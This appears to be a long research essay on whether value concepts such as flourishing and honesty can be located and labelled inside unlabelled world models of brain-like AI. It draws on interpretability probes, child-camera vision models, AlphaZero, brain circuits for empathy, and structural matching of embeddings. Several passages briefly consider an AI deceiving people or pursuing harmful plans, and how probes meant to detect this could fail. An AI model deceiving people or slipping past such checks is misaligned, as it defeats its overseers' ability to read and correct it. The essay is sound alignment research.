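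Finding one concept is a much smaller job than labelling everything. Imagine showing the system scenes, some with people whose lives are going well and some without, while recording every node. Suppose that an unrelated node is as likely to be on as off in any scene, independently of the others. Then each scene eliminates about half of the unrelated nodes that remain, and after 24 scenes fewer than one of the original 10 million should be left, since

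$$\frac{10{,}000{,}000}{2^{24}} \approx 0.6.$$

Real nodes would be harder to separate. Those for laughter, sunlight and healthy skin would often be active in the same scenes as those for flourishing, so they would survive the elimination together. The concept might also be spread over many nodes. The search could therefore take far more than 24 scenes, but the number needn't be close to 10 million. Most of the effort would go into choosing the scenes and deciding which of them show flourishing.

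### Unlabelled, impossible to label, and alien

A language model's internal parts are just as unlabelled as those of a brain-like AI, but its input and output carry labels because they are words.

A brain-like learner also has labelled inputs and outputs, but the labels are things like "brightness of pixel 4,017" or "force at the left wrist". Its designers also know what triggers the reward function, since they wrote it. These labels are accurate but only distantly related to a concept like honesty.

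The difference shrinks if the brain-like system also reads text and hears people talk, as Byrnes assumes it will. In sketching a plan to make such an AI value human flourishing, he assumed that a system exposed to a lot of human language would learn the concept, because it would need the concept to understand people who use the phrase. He suggested starting by showing the system videos and checking which internal activity appears when a character says "human flourishing".

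Being unlabelled is therefore different from being impossible to label, though some learned knowledge, such as the charismatic salesperson's knack, may be both.

A concept could also be alien, meaning that it divides up the world so differently from human concepts that no human word or short description fits it. Byrnes's thought experiment gives no reason to expect this, because the tire and the hubcap are ordinary human concepts with their names removed. He does expect a brain-like AI to go on to invent its own concepts, and some of those might well be alien, but that separate claim concerns new concepts more than the ones people would be looking for.

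Some values are also easier to label from outside than others. Flourishing is visible in other people's lives, so there are plenty of examples. Byrnes contrasts it with an AI's concept of itself being sincerely helpful. To label that concept, a researcher would have to identify moments when the AI is being sincerely helpful, but from outside, sincere help looks the same as help given for an ulterior motive. This would also be a problem for a language model.

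### The case that a brain-like world model would be easier to read

Byrnes offered the thought experiment in reply to Valentin Forch, a commenter who thinks a brain-like world model should be easier to understand than today's systems. Forch argues that perception sets people apart from current AI, and by perception he means finding a stable hierarchy of abstractions in a mass of sensory data. He thinks the planning that builds on perception is comparatively simple and that researchers already know algorithms for it.

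He would therefore train a system, discard the part that decides what to do (the policy), and keep the world model for ordinary planning software to query. He expects this world model to be more compact than the largest language models and closer to the human mind. It would also be separate from the policy, whereas in a single network the two may be mixed.

Byrnes replied that "easier" doesn't matter without a workable plan. He compared it to being hit by an asteroid 100 kilometres across instead of 150, which is better but still kills everyone. He also denied that anyone could leave out learning from reward. A mathematician whose proof strategy fails is less likely to try it on the next similar problem, and Byrnes regards this as reinforcement learning. He thinks a system without it couldn't do what makes human-level AI valuable, so companies that kept it would outcompete those that didn't.

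That is a strong objection to Forch's safety plan, but it matters less for where a concept would be easier to find, because a researcher can search a world model that still has a policy attached.

Forch also had a partial answer to the question about the 200 million deaths. He would run the policy inside the world model, which predicts what follows from each action, and check the simulated outcome. This requires a label only for the outcome, not for every node in the plan, but the world model must be accurate enough to predict that outcome. A label for deaths may be manageable, but labeling a loss of human flourishing raises the original problem again on a smaller scale.

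He argues for compactness on the grounds that far fewer than 100 high-level states would be active at any one time, asking, "How many things can you imagine at once?" To find these states, he would change the input slightly and see which states stay the same.

However, a low count of active parts isn't unique to brain-like systems. The sparse autoencoders that Yu and colleagues used on language models also give a researcher a short list of 64 active features per token, but only because their designers imposed that limit. A short list doesn't solve the speed problem either, because reading 100 labels at one a second takes 500 times as long as having the thought.

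Forch's count also relies on introspection, which covers only the thoughts people notice. Byrnes's few thousand nodes might describe the same thought in more detail. Both figures are guesses. The human brain has on the order of 100 trillion connections, far more than a typical language model has weights, so a brain-like AI would not necessarily be compact.

Closeness to the human mind is a more promising reason, but one of Forch's own remarks raises a difficulty. He said that a sociopath's world model would differ from a typical person's because the states that describe the self would respond differently when others get hurt. If he is right, a brain-like AI with the nonhuman drives that Byrnes expects might share most human concepts but differ from us in those about other people's suffering.

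### What a separate world model would buy

*World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* argues at greater length that advanced AI will have a single, separate and readable world model. Its argument is that everything is connected to everything else, so a capable planner needs access to all of its knowledge at once. For example, an AI might play chess against someone while arguing with them. The argument may distract the opponent, and the opponent's moves may reveal how they think, so two isolated models, one for each activity, would miss useful information. If many parts of the system use the same concepts, those concepts should be stored in a consistent format. According to the post, a researcher who worked out that format might then be able to interpret the whole world model in one go.

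The post acknowledges that language models didn't appear to have a unified world model. When researchers edited a model's memory to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, its answers about the tower reflected the change, but it didn't mention the tower when discussing Rome. Its facts about Rome were apparently not all stored in one place. The post's preferred explanation is that either a unified world model exists and researchers have missed it, or one becomes useful only at higher levels of ability. This is possible, but it makes the prediction hard to test on current systems.

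I doubt that a consistent format would help as much as the post suggests. Every entry in Byrnes's imaginary file already has the same form, "this node implies that node with this strength", and the file is still unreadable. A researcher who knows the format can parse the entries without knowing what they refer to. The hope of interpreting everything at once depends on a separate assumption, that different learners arrive at the same concepts because of how the world is structured.

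An earlier proposal, *Finding Goals in the World Model* (2022), assumes an AI built with a separate world model. The assumed system is a scaled-up relative of EfficientZero, a game-playing program in the MuZero family. The paper proposes finding a particular person inside the world model and inferring what that person wants from how they act, rather than searching for a concept such as flourishing.

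The inference treats a person as pursuing a goal to the extent that they do better at it than chance. For a candidate goal $U$, let $p(U)$ be the probability that a randomly chosen way of behaving would serve $U$ at least as well as the person's own behaviour. A small $p(U)$ is evidence that the person is trying to achieve $U$. The method also favours simple goals, so the weight on each candidate is roughly

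$$\text{weight}(U) \propto \frac{2^{-K(U)}}{p(U)},$$

where $K(U)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies $U$.

For example, suppose a parent's conduct keeps a child healthy better than 999 in 1,000 random ways of behaving would, but is only average at accumulating string. Then $p$ is 1/1,000 for the child's health and 1/2 for string. If the health goal takes 5 more bits to specify than the string goal, its weight falls by a factor of 32, but it still outweighs the string goal by about 16 to 1.

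The calculation needs the person as an input, and finding a person in an unlabelled model is the same kind of problem as finding a concept. According to the proposal, nobody knows, even in principle, how to identify all the computations in a neural network's world model, and the model may divide up the world very differently from people, which would push the inference toward strange goals. One of the proposal's three contributors had expected the modular design to make alignment significantly easier, but came to think alignment would be harder than he had believed.

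A commenter suggested that if researchers could already pick out the bundles of preferences inside the model, they could look for the one that becomes active when the system talks to its operator. They would then be labelling the bundle by when it becomes active, as Byrnes would with the videos. A separate world model narrows down where to look, but the label still has to come from somewhere else.

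### Models trained on what one child saw

Experiments can partly answer whether learners without text form concepts that people would recognise. Some of the most relevant evidence comes from networks trained on recordings from a camera on a young child's head. The best known is CVCL (Child's View for Contrastive Learning), which Vong, Wang and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2024. It learned from 61 hours of one child's experience between the ages of 6 and 25 months, using about 600,000 video frames matched to 37,500 utterances the child heard.

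CVCL has one network for images and another for speech. Each turns its input into a list of numbers, and training makes the lists for a frame and the utterance that went with it similar to each other and different from the rest. For a batch of $N$ pairs, half of the training objective is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\log\frac{\exp(v_i\cdot u_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(v_i\cdot u_j/\tau)},$$

where $v_i$ is the list for frame $i$, $u_i$ is the list for its utterance, and $\tau$ sets how sharply the objective separates good matches from bad ones. The other half swaps the roles of frames and utterances. With two pairs and $\tau = 1$, a frame that scores 2 with its own utterance and 0 with the other one gets a matching probability of about 0.88.

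CVCL is useful here because of the order of its training. Vong and colleagues first trained the image network on the child's video alone, then froze all of it except one final linear layer before adding the speech. The network therefore formed its visual features without any speech, and a linear map was enough to connect many of them to words afterward.

The test was to pick which of four frames matched a word. *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* (Vong and Lake, 2025) reports that CVCL did well on 22 categories from the child's own surroundings but only modestly on 64 categories shown in unfamiliar images. Vong and Lake then trained new models separately on recordings from three children, using software to transcribe over 500 hours of video. The models learned words from each child's recordings, though the speech matched what was in view better for some children than for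 others.

The new tests covered 41 categories for the three children, including knees, jeans, porches, balls and bananas. Each of these can appear in a photograph, and a parent is quite likely to name it while the child is looking at it, but neither is true of honesty. Among the reported examples, "boy" comes closest to the concept of people in general.

### Concepts the child never heard named

Ke, Tsutsui and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Hidden Visual Concepts Beyond Linguistic Input in Infant Learning*, asked whether CVCL had visual concepts for things nobody named on the recordings, such as a rug. They took labels from CLIP, a larger model trained on images and captions from the internet.

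CLIP can score how well any word fits any picture. The researchers showed CVCL pictures of single objects and recorded how strongly each neuron responded to each picture. They then labeled each neuron with the word, from a list of about 30,000, whose CLIP scores across the pictures best matched the neuron's responses. For example, a neuron that responds strongly to rugs and weakly to everything else gets the label "rug" because its responses resemble CLIP's scores for that word.

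The labels covered slightly less than half of the 200 kinds of object in the pictures. Networks trained on broad collections of internet images covered more than half. But a version of CVCL with random weights in its image network still covered about 28 percent. Most of CVCL's coverage therefore doesn't depend on learning, and the child's experience accounts for perhaps 20 percentage points.

The procedure gives every neuron a word even if none fits, so it can't by itself reveal an alien concept. Ke and colleagues show several neurons whose labels have little to do with the pictures that activate them most. They therefore added a second test, which uses the neuron labelled "rug" to pick out the rug from four pictures. They report strong recognition of objects outside the vocabulary, but the test pictures came from the same collection they had used to choose the neurons, which probably inflates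 the result.

CVCL's image network learned before the model received any speech, so its neurons for named objects formed without words, just as its neuron for rugs did. This makes the finding less surprising than it sounds, but more useful for the question of labels, because someone with a good enough outside dictionary can name parts of a visual learner that never learned names itself.

Less encouragingly, the same study found that CVCL's early layers resembled those of the internet-trained networks but its final layers differed significantly. Early layers respond to simple visual patterns and later ones to more abstract categories, and value concepts are highly abstract. Ke and colleagues attribute the difference to the narrow range of scenes one child sees. If they are right, a learner with more experience would resemble the other networks more closely, but their experiment can't rule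 out that the difference would persist however much the learner saw.

### Chess concepts without names

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, given the rules but no human games. It is a good place to look for alien concepts because it became far stronger than any person without learning from people. It also has a value function, although that function scores only the expected result of the game.

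In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (PNAS, 2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts in AlphaZero that human players lacked. They searched for directions that separated the network's activations along its preferred line of play from its activations along lines it had rejected. They kept a direction only if it was teachable, meaning that an earlier version of AlphaZero, after training on example positions for the concept, chose better moves in other positions of the same kind. They also compared the directions with activations from human games and from AlphaZero's own games, to screen out concepts that human play already contained.

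Four top grandmasters then tried to learn the surviving concepts. Each solved some puzzles, studied AlphaZero's choices in positions that illustrated the same concepts, and then solved new puzzles. All four improved. The concepts were never named, and the grandmasters learned them from examples alone.

This is evidence that people can sometimes grasp an unlabelled concept, even one that no human had before. But four players is a very small group, and the researchers had discarded concepts that they couldn't teach to another network. The experiment therefore shows that people can grasp some of AlphaZero's unfamiliar concepts, but it doesn't show how many they can't.

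Labelling is also unusually easy in chess. Positions are exactly specified, anyone can generate more of them, and the program's play is a better guide to whether a student has understood than the experts' judgment is. For flourishing, human judgment is the standard, and there is no better judge to check it against.

### Reading a plan, and measuring surprise

Byrnes's challenge was to read a plan, and researchers have done this in a simple game. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned from reward to play Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto target squares. They guessed that the network represented, for each square, the direction from which it would next step onto the square and the direction in which it would push a box off it. Linear probes could read both from the activations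 well before the moves took place. By altering the activations along the probes' vectors, they could get the network to follow a different route.

The network had never been trained on text, and its internal units had no labels, like Byrnes's nodes. The researchers succeeded because they had a good guess about what to look for and could get labels by letting the network play on and recording what it did. A company could in principle label an AI's plans in the same way, by watching what the AI does next, as long as nothing irreversible happens first. But a box being pushed left is visible on the board immediately, while it may take years to tell whether a plan made someone's life better, and people who watched the whole thing may still disagree.

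Researchers can test a video model for a concept without finding any particular unit. Meta's V-JEPA learns without text, by predicting hidden parts of a video in terms of its own learned features rather than pixels. *Intuitive Physics Understanding Emerges from Self-Supervised Pretraining on Natural Videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) measured how far the model's predictions fell from what came next, a rough counterpart of surprise. The test used pairs of clips, one possible and one impossible. In an impossible clip, for instance, an object might vanish while it was behind a screen. V-JEPA's error was reliably larger for the impossible clips.

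The model must therefore keep track of something like the continued existence of hidden objects, a concept that infants have and that nobody labelled for the model. The test works because the impossible clip shows something that cannot physically happen. A similar test for honesty would need pairs of clips that differ only in whether someone keeps a promise. Prediction error would be a poor measure there because people often break promises, and a model that had watched enough broken promises might have a higher prediction error when someone kept one.

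## Supplying labels from outside, in machines and in the human brain

If training leaves an AI's internal activity unlabelled, people can try to supply the labels themselves. Byrnes has sketched a way to do this for a brain-like AI. He modelled it on the human brain, where he thinks evolution solved a similar problem. People have innate feelings about one another's suffering, although no gene can specify where in the brain the thought "she is in pain" is.

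### Small predictors attached to the world model

Byrnes's proposal relies on small learned models that he calls Thought Assessors. Each one takes in activity from the world model and predicts one fact about the current thought. He thinks their counterparts in people predict bodily reactions such as salivation. AI designers could choose other things for them to predict, such as whether a plan involves deceiving anyone.

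The input to a Thought Assessor is activity that nobody needs to understand, and the output is a number. The training signal is the correct answer, which comes from outside the world model. In the simplest version,

$$\hat{y} = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \Delta w = \eta\,(y - \hat{y})\,h,$$

where $h$ is the activity, $\hat{y}$ is the output, $y$ is the correct answer (1 or 0) and $\eta$ sets the speed of learning. Suppose the output is 0.2 when the correct answer is 1. The weight of every active node then rises in proportion to the error of 0.8, while the weights of silent nodes stay the same. After enough examples, the large weights belong to nodes that tend to be active when the answer is 1. The designers don't have to know where the concept is, because training can find it wherever it happened to form.

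To get labels for flourishing, Byrnes would have the AI watch YouTube videos while people mark, second by second, when someone on screen is flourishing or says the words "human flourishing". He expects the resulting predictor to connect most strongly to the AI's concept of flourishing, if it has one, and more weakly to related concepts such as happiness, love and wisdom. It might also learn to respond to talk of flourishing rather than flourishing itself. He calls this a lousy method with a better than zero chance of working.

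Video also shows only what other people do. An AI that watches Alice deceive Bob may learn to recognise deception between people on a screen without learning to recognise when it is about to deceive someone itself. Byrnes calls this the first-person problem and has no firm solution. The obvious alternative is to let the AI act and label its actions, but some of those actions might be dangerous. The labels would also not distinguish "the AI said something dishonest" from "someone caught the AI saying something dishonest".

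### A predictor for every word in the dictionary

Byrnes also suggests 30,000 Thought Assessors, one for each word in the dictionary, to help people see what the AI is thinking about. The first would indicate whether a thought relates to aardvarks, and the last whether it relates to zooplankton. Their outputs would go to the programmers and would not affect the AI's motivations or actions.

He hopes this would add about 1 percent to the AI's computation, but admits he doesn't know. The figures in his thought experiment about the unlabelled world model make that look optimistic. That model has 10 million nodes and a billion links, so connecting every node to 30,000 predictors would add 300 billion links, 300 times as many as it already has. Staying within 1 percent would limit each predictor to about 330 nodes. The designers could first compress the nodes' activity into a summary that all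 the predictors share, but then the predictors could detect only what the summary preserved.

Byrnes worries that Thought Assessors would provide a "small, foggy, and distorted window" into the world model. Thirty thousand words are few compared with millions of nodes, and the world model may contain concepts that no word fits. A list of topics also leaves out how they relate to one another, so a plan to poison a reservoir and a plan to stop someone else from poisoning it would activate many of the same words. And a predictor, like a probe, can learn something that accompanies the intended concept instead of the concept itself.

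### How this differs from probing a language model

The formula above also describes a linear probe on a language model, trained in the usual way. In the comments under *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Byrnes, 2026), Byrnes agrees that there is no sharp line between a model with a probe attached and a model with an extra output, and describes them as two ways of thinking about the same thing.

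However, the labels come from different places. Someone who wants a hundred examples of a rare word can find them in seconds by searching a large collection of text. In video, the examples arrive in real time. People speak roughly 150 words a minute, so a word that makes up one in a million spoken words turns up about once every 111 hours, and a hundred examples would take about 11,000 hours of talk. Many copies of the AI could watch in parallel, and a picture of an aardvark counts as an example even if nobody names it, but a person or a program still has to identify the animal.

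Another AI could supply the labels. Ke and colleagues used CLIP this way to label CVCL's neurons, and a language model that accepts video could similarly label millions of scenes for honesty or care. Because these labels would come from a system that learned from text, the brain-like AI would gain much of the language model's advantage in starting a search, but also inherit the language model's mistakes about what honesty is.

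### How the brain might recognise a person

Evolution could not use captions to label the concepts that a brain learns. Yet people often feel bad when they learn that a friend is suffering, even if the friend is in another country, out of sight and hearing. Byrnes concludes that activity inside the learned world model can trigger an innate reward signal, so some innate circuit must be able to recognise that activity.

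*Neuroscience of human social instincts* (Byrnes, 2024) divides the brain into a part that learns from scratch, including the cortex, and a part with genetically specified circuits, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. It proposes that the second part contains crude detectors for simple sensory patterns, such as a face, a human gait or a voice. Any of these detectors can turn on a single innate signal that means, roughly, "this is about another person".

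The detectors work only when a person can be seen or heard. The next ingredient is therefore a predictor, like a Thought Assessor, that takes activity from the cortex as input and the innate person signal as its label. Once it has learned which activity goes with people, its output can turn on the person signal without the detectors.

This could go wrong if the detectors fire while a person is thinking about something else. If a friend walks in while a man is daydreaming about dinner, for example, the predictor could learn to associate people with dinner. In Byrnes's account, the detectors prevent this by drawing attention to whatever set them off, so thoughts of the friend replace thoughts of dinner before the predictor learns anything.

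The other danger comes later, when the man thinks about his friend while alone. A simplified predictor might add up weights, with a learning rate of 0.5. Two visits raise the weight on the node for the friend from 0 to 0.5 and then to 0.75. When the man later thinks of the friend, the predictor outputs 0.75, but the detectors find nobody, so the correct answer appears to be 0. Ordinary learning would reduce the weight to 0.375, and the next such thought would reduce it to about 0.19, so the friend would soon register as a person only when in the room.

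Byrnes solves this by making the learning rate depend on attention. The predictor learns while the man is attending to his senses. While he is remembering or imagining something, it still produces an output but learns almost nothing, so the weight stays at 0.75. The man also spends plenty of time looking at things that aren't people, which teaches the predictor when not to produce an output.

### From a person to a person's suffering

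So far the circuit can detect only that a thought concerns a person. Byrnes adds a second predictor to recognise suffering, which gets its labels from the man's own body. His brainstem has direct access to whether he is in distress, so the predictor can learn which activity in his cortex goes with feeling distressed. It learns only while he is attending to his own bodily sensations.

When the person signal turns on, it briefly cuts the man's attention to those sensations. Any activity in his cortex that represents a feeling should then reflect what he is thinking about, which is his friend. If the friend seems distressed, the second predictor responds much as it would to the man's own distress. A simple rule can then combine the two signals. If both are on, somebody else seems to be suffering. Byrnes thinks another innate variable then determines whether the suffering feels bad to the man,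 as it does for a friend, or good, as it may for an enemy.

If he is right, social instincts can respond directly only to what other people seem to feel. When someone imagines that a friend is looking at a saxophone, the brainstem cannot use that information, because it has no concept of a saxophone. It does have innate signals for arousal, body temperature and goosebumps.

### How much of this has evidence behind it

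Byrnes describes the crude detectors and the predictors as "rock-solid in my mind". He feels "pretty good" about the control of attention and the readout of other people's feelings, and regards the specific instincts he builds from them as much more speculative. The detectors have the most straightforward support. Nearly all animals have innate behaviours toward their own species, such as mating, parenting and herding, which require some way of recognising their own kind.

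The evidence for the rest of Byrnes's proposal is weaker. He cites Bartal and colleagues (2014), who found that rats free other rats from restraints only if they feel friendly toward them. But he grants that his circuit isn't needed to explain this kind of helping, because happy rats may squeak in a particular way that other rats find rewarding. He also doesn't know where in the brain the person signal is. His best guess is a group of cells in the hypothalamus, and he suggests looking for it by first finding an innate detector, such as the one for faces, and then studying the cells it connects to. The latest version of the paper, *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), is still subtitled "a sketch".

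Brain imaging fits one part of Byrnes's account. Fiske (2009) writes in *From Dehumanization and Objectification, to Rehumanization* that people categorise someone as human, and so as having a mind, before they empathise. Byrnes's circuit would work in the same order, but adults could also have learned this order.

Beren Millidge proposed a simpler explanation of empathy in 2023. He argued that it arises naturally when a learned reward model generalises from one's own situation to someone else's, in which case evolution had no need to build a special circuit. In *Against empathy-by-default*, Byrnes replies that the two situations aren't very similar, and that brains easily learn different feelings about things that have more in common, such as tofu and feta. Byrnes adds in *Social drives 1* (2025) that learning should erase any such overgeneralisation. If a friend's pain never led to a negative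 reward, the brain would soon stop predicting one.

An experiment in *Psychological Science* suggests that ordinary learning can help produce concern for others. USC Dornsife, whose psychologists ran the experiment, reports that people came to care more about someone after that person's joy had become linked to a reward for themselves, and that the effect continued when the rewards stopped. This slightly favours Millidge's view, since the concern grew out of association. However, the participants presumably already had whatever social instincts people have, so the experiment can't show that association would be enough without them.

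### Can the genome reach a learned concept at all?

In *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022), AI alignment researcher Alex Turner argues that innate circuits can't detect abstract thoughts directly. He compares the genome to someone who wants an AI to value trees and plans to have it count the trees in its world model. Nobody can write the counting code before training, because nobody knows which activity will represent a tree. Likewise, the genome can't specify in advance which neural activity will represent death, cheating or family. It can wire up a detector for cute faces, because the nerve cells that carry signals from the eye are in predictable places, but learned concepts have no predictable place.

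If concepts form in roughly the same arrangement in everybody, a circuit could find the concept of a person by its usual location in the brain. Turner's counterexample is people blind from birth. Their brains develop very different functional areas, so such a circuit would probably miss the concept, yet they care about others as much as anyone does.

This is a good argument against fixed addresses, but it doesn't rule out Byrnes's predictor. In a blind child, a voice or a touch could provide the label, and the predictor would learn from whichever activity accompanied it. Turner's and Byrnes's accounts are fairly close. Both writers accept that genes can build sensory detectors and a learning process, but they disagree about whether the result includes an innate signal that reliably tracks an abstract thought.

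Turner initially gave less than a 4 percent chance that the genome had evolved a way to detect thoughts about other people. His later estimates, for innate access to several interesting mental events, were 8 percent, then 3 percent, then 30 percent in October 2024. The last change followed work on gradient routing, a training method that confines what a network learns from chosen data to a chosen region. If the brain does something similar, some concepts may form in roughly predictable places. The tenfold increase suggests that the original case was less secure than the post's title implies.

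Jacob Cannell, replying to Turner's post, thinks evolution must have solved the problem many times. He calls the solution proxy matching. An innate circuit responds to something that tends to accompany the target, and during a critical period its response is enough to single out the right learned concept. The learned concept then gradually takes over. A newly hatched chick, for example, follows large things that move nearby. These are normally its parents, and after the critical period it follows only them. If a person or a glider is there instead, the chick may become attached to that.

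For empathy, Cannell's proxies are the outward signs of emotion, such as facial expressions, tone of voice and pupil size. Byrnes's account is similar, except that the label for distress comes from the observer's own body rather than the other person's face.

Turner objects that imprinting works on things an animal can see, which were never inaccessible. He can't think of a proxy that would reliably pick out "someone is cheating me". Cannell replies that the method only has to be reasonably reliable in a normal early environment. Proxies therefore seem likely to work best for concepts with a characteristic look or sound, and may work less well for cheating, which can look exactly like fair dealing.

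Another commenter argues that evolution built complex systems for regulating the body long before the cortex existed. Because the cortex learns partly by predicting signals from those systems, its concepts are connected to them from the start. For example, imagining a dangerous person with a weapon can set off the body's fear response. Turner agrees that the post should have said more about these older circuits, but asks for evidence that they give the genome access to abstract concepts.

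### What the human case shows

If Byrnes or Cannell is broadly right, the brain finds a value-related concept in an unlabelled world model without using words. If Millidge is right, the brain never locates the concept, but people still come to care about one another through some process that doesn't require words. Either case suggests that a learner's concepts may be within reach even if they didn't come from text.

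But the human process makes mistakes in both directions. According to *Social drives 1*, an observer may fail to sympathize with someone who is suffering because they look away, think of the sufferer as an enemy, or attend to a deformity instead of the face. Sympathy is unpleasant, so people also have a motive to do these things. In the opposite direction, people feel sympathy for teddy bears. A more serious example from Byrnes is Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who tried to help the company's chatbot LaMDA.

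The process also depends on a human body and upbringing. A child's crude detectors only need to respond to other humans, who are present from birth and whose faces and voices vary little. The child's own pain also provides labels for other people's pain. An AI without any counterpart to pain would lack those labels, so its designers would have to build in a counterpart or supply examples from outside. Unlike the genome, designers can wait until the world model exists, test what a predictor has learned and add labels where it fails. They would need these abilities to teach an AI about flourishing, because a body can signal that something hurts now but has no signal for a life that is going well.

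## Matching an unlabelled model to human concepts by structure alone

So far every label has come from an example, whether a sentence, a video or a child's own pain. It may be possible to label a model without examples, by using the relations between concepts. Cats are more like dogs than like aeroplanes, for people and quite possibly for any system that has to deal with all three. If an unlabelled model has the same pattern of relations as a model whose parts have names, a researcher could line up the two patterns and copy the names across.

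### Three concepts and three distances

Suppose a labelled model contains the concepts cat, dog and horse, and some measure of similarity puts cat and dog 1 apart, dog and horse 2 apart, and cat and horse 3 apart. An unlabelled model contains nodes 17, 42 and 88. Nodes 42 and 88 are 1 apart, 17 and 88 are 2 apart, and 17 and 42 are 3 apart. Node 88 has the two shorter distances, as dog does, so it must be dog. That makes node 42 cat and node 17 horse. Each of the other five ways to pair the nodes with the names gets at least two distances wrong.

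Now suppose two of the distances are equal, with kindness and cruelty 1 apart and each 2 from the concept of a person. The researcher can identify the node for a person, but can't tell from the structure which of the other two is kindness and which is cruelty. Measuring the distances more precisely won't help. Adding a fourth concept would distinguish them if it were nearer to one than the other, as gratitude presumably is to kindness.

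With more concepts, the task is to find the pairing $\pi$ with the smallest total mismatch,

$$\min_{\pi} \sum_{i,j}\left(X_{ij}-Y_{\pi(i)\pi(j)}\right)^2,$$

where $X_{ij}$ is the distance between concepts $i$ and $j$ in the labelled model and $Y$ holds the distances in the unlabelled one. Ten concepts allow 3.6 million pairings, and a hundred allow about $10^{158}$. But a hundred concepts also have 4,950 distances to compare, against 45 for ten, so a larger problem may have a clearer answer even though the answer is harder to find.

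### Why two learners might share a structure

Matching by structure alone works only if the two systems divide up the world in roughly the same way. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, expects that they will. His natural abstraction hypothesis holds that different learners converge on the same concepts because the relevant information is repeated in many places. In an exchange with Byrnes, he gave the example of daytime. A light meter reading outside a house helps predict the reading outside an office at the same moment, and "daytime" is the variable that captures what all such readings have in common. One learner may see only streets and another only rooftops, but both will predict light levels better if they have that variable.

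Wentworth extends this to concepts that people don't have yet. Someone from a desert tribe may have no concept of snow, but could understand it after seeing it. He expects an advanced AI's new concepts to be similarly unfamiliar to people but understandable.

In machine learning, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed a similar idea in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, that neural networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They argued that the more tasks a network must perform, the fewer representations will work for all of them, and that large networks are more likely to find the best representation if there is one. They added that training favours simple solutions, which narrows the choice further.

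They backed this with a derivation for an idealised world made up of separate events. For one family of learning methods, training leads to

$$\langle f(a), f(b)\rangle = \log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)} + c,$$

where $f(a)$ is the list of numbers that represents event $a$, the left side measures how similar two such lists are, $P(a,b)$ is the probability that $a$ and $b$ occur close together, and $c$ is a constant. If each of two events fills a tenth of all moments, chance alone would make them coincide 1 percent of the time. If they in fact coincide 5 percent of the time, the logarithm is log 5, or about 1.6. A camera and a diary that both recorded every event would contain the same coincidences, so learners trained on either would arrive at the same similarities.

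The weak point of matching by structure alone is the assumption that both records are complete. Huh and colleagues credit a reviewer with a counterexample, the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech", which is easy to write but very hard to convey in a photograph. They accept that two models can't converge on information that only one of them has.

*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that different models share a good deal of semantic structure but rejects the claim that this structure reflects an underlying Platonic reality. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) finds no consensus on what the models are supposed to be converging to. A researcher who only wants labels doesn't need to settle this question, because shared structure is useful whatever produced it.

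### A readable model to match against

Byrnes has suggested matching a brain-like AI's world model against a "reference world-model" that people can read. His example is Cyc, a hand-built store of common-sense knowledge with hundreds of thousands of concepts that people have labelled. He prefers this to starting from a description of objects in three-dimensional space, because many things people care about, such as honesty or even daytime, are hard to state in terms of objects and positions. (Wentworth replied that his abstractions don't have to be objects in one place either.)

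Byrnes wanted the match so that he could prove things about what an AI is trying to do, but he thinks that most likely nobody can. He expects at best a fuzzy match, with several entries on one side corresponding to several on the other and gaps in both. He finds "the faintest glimmer of hope" in unsupervised machine translation, in which software learns to translate between two languages from separate collections of text, without any translated sentences. He reasons that if parts of two world models match in internal structure, they probably describe the same thing.

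The experiments since then have mostly used language models, not Cyc, as the readable side.

### From one text model to another

The most impressive results come from matching one text model with another. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, worked with models that turn a passage into a single list of numbers, called an embedding. Two such models produce lists that look unrelated, even for the same passage. The researchers gave their method, vec2vec, a million embeddings from each of two models. The two sets came from different passages, so vec2vec never received a matching pair.

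Vec2vec trains a translator from each space to the other. A second network learns to distinguish translated embeddings from genuine ones, and the translator learns to produce embeddings that pass as genuine. That alone would allow a translator to turn the embedding of a passage about tax into a convincing embedding of a passage about football. Training therefore also requires that translating an embedding to the other space and back returns the original, and that passages whose embeddings were close together stay close after translation. When the researchers removed any one of the main components, the translator they tested did no better than chance.

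The researchers scored the translations by checking whether the nearest of 8,192 candidates to each translated embedding came from the same passage. For models built on different base networks, it did between 82 and 100 percent of the time. The researchers had trained the translators on search queries and Wikipedia text, and most translators also did well on tweets. On hospital records, accuracy for the same pairs of models fell to between 1 and 60 percent.

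Success also depended on luck. Of 15 training runs between two unrelated models, only 3 reached 80 percent accuracy in the time allowed. Jha and colleagues could check each run because they had the passages. With a truly unlabelled model, a researcher would need some other way to tell which translators were good.

This could be useful for transferring labels from an old language model to a new one. It is weaker evidence about brain-like AI, since both models had learned from human writing. When one of the models was CLIP, which learns from images and captions, accuracy ranged from almost zero to 72 percent, and the test passages were still all text.

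### From words to pictures

A vision model trained without captions, such as Meta's DINOv2, is a closer stand-in for a brain-like learner. Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, tried to match such models to language models using only the distances between categories within each model. For each category, such as cats or aeroplanes, they averaged a vision model's activations over many pictures and a language model's activations over several phrases. Then they searched for the pairing with the least mismatch between the two sets of distances, as in the cat, dog and horse example.

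One study compared more than 30 vision models with 27 language models. With ten categories, most vision models beat the 10 percent expected from guessing. DINOv2 did best, with up to 80 percent of categories correct on one collection of pictures and 100 percent on another.

The search has to find the best pairing, because even a slightly worse one may match most concepts wrongly. In one comparison on ten categories, the best pairing was entirely correct every time, while three approximate search methods that found somewhat worse pairings got only 19 to 38 percent of the categories right. But an exact search soon becomes impractical as the number of concepts grows. The running time of the researchers' own method grows with the fifth power of that number, so doubling the number multiplies the time by 32. The method could guarantee the best pairing only up to about 40 categories.

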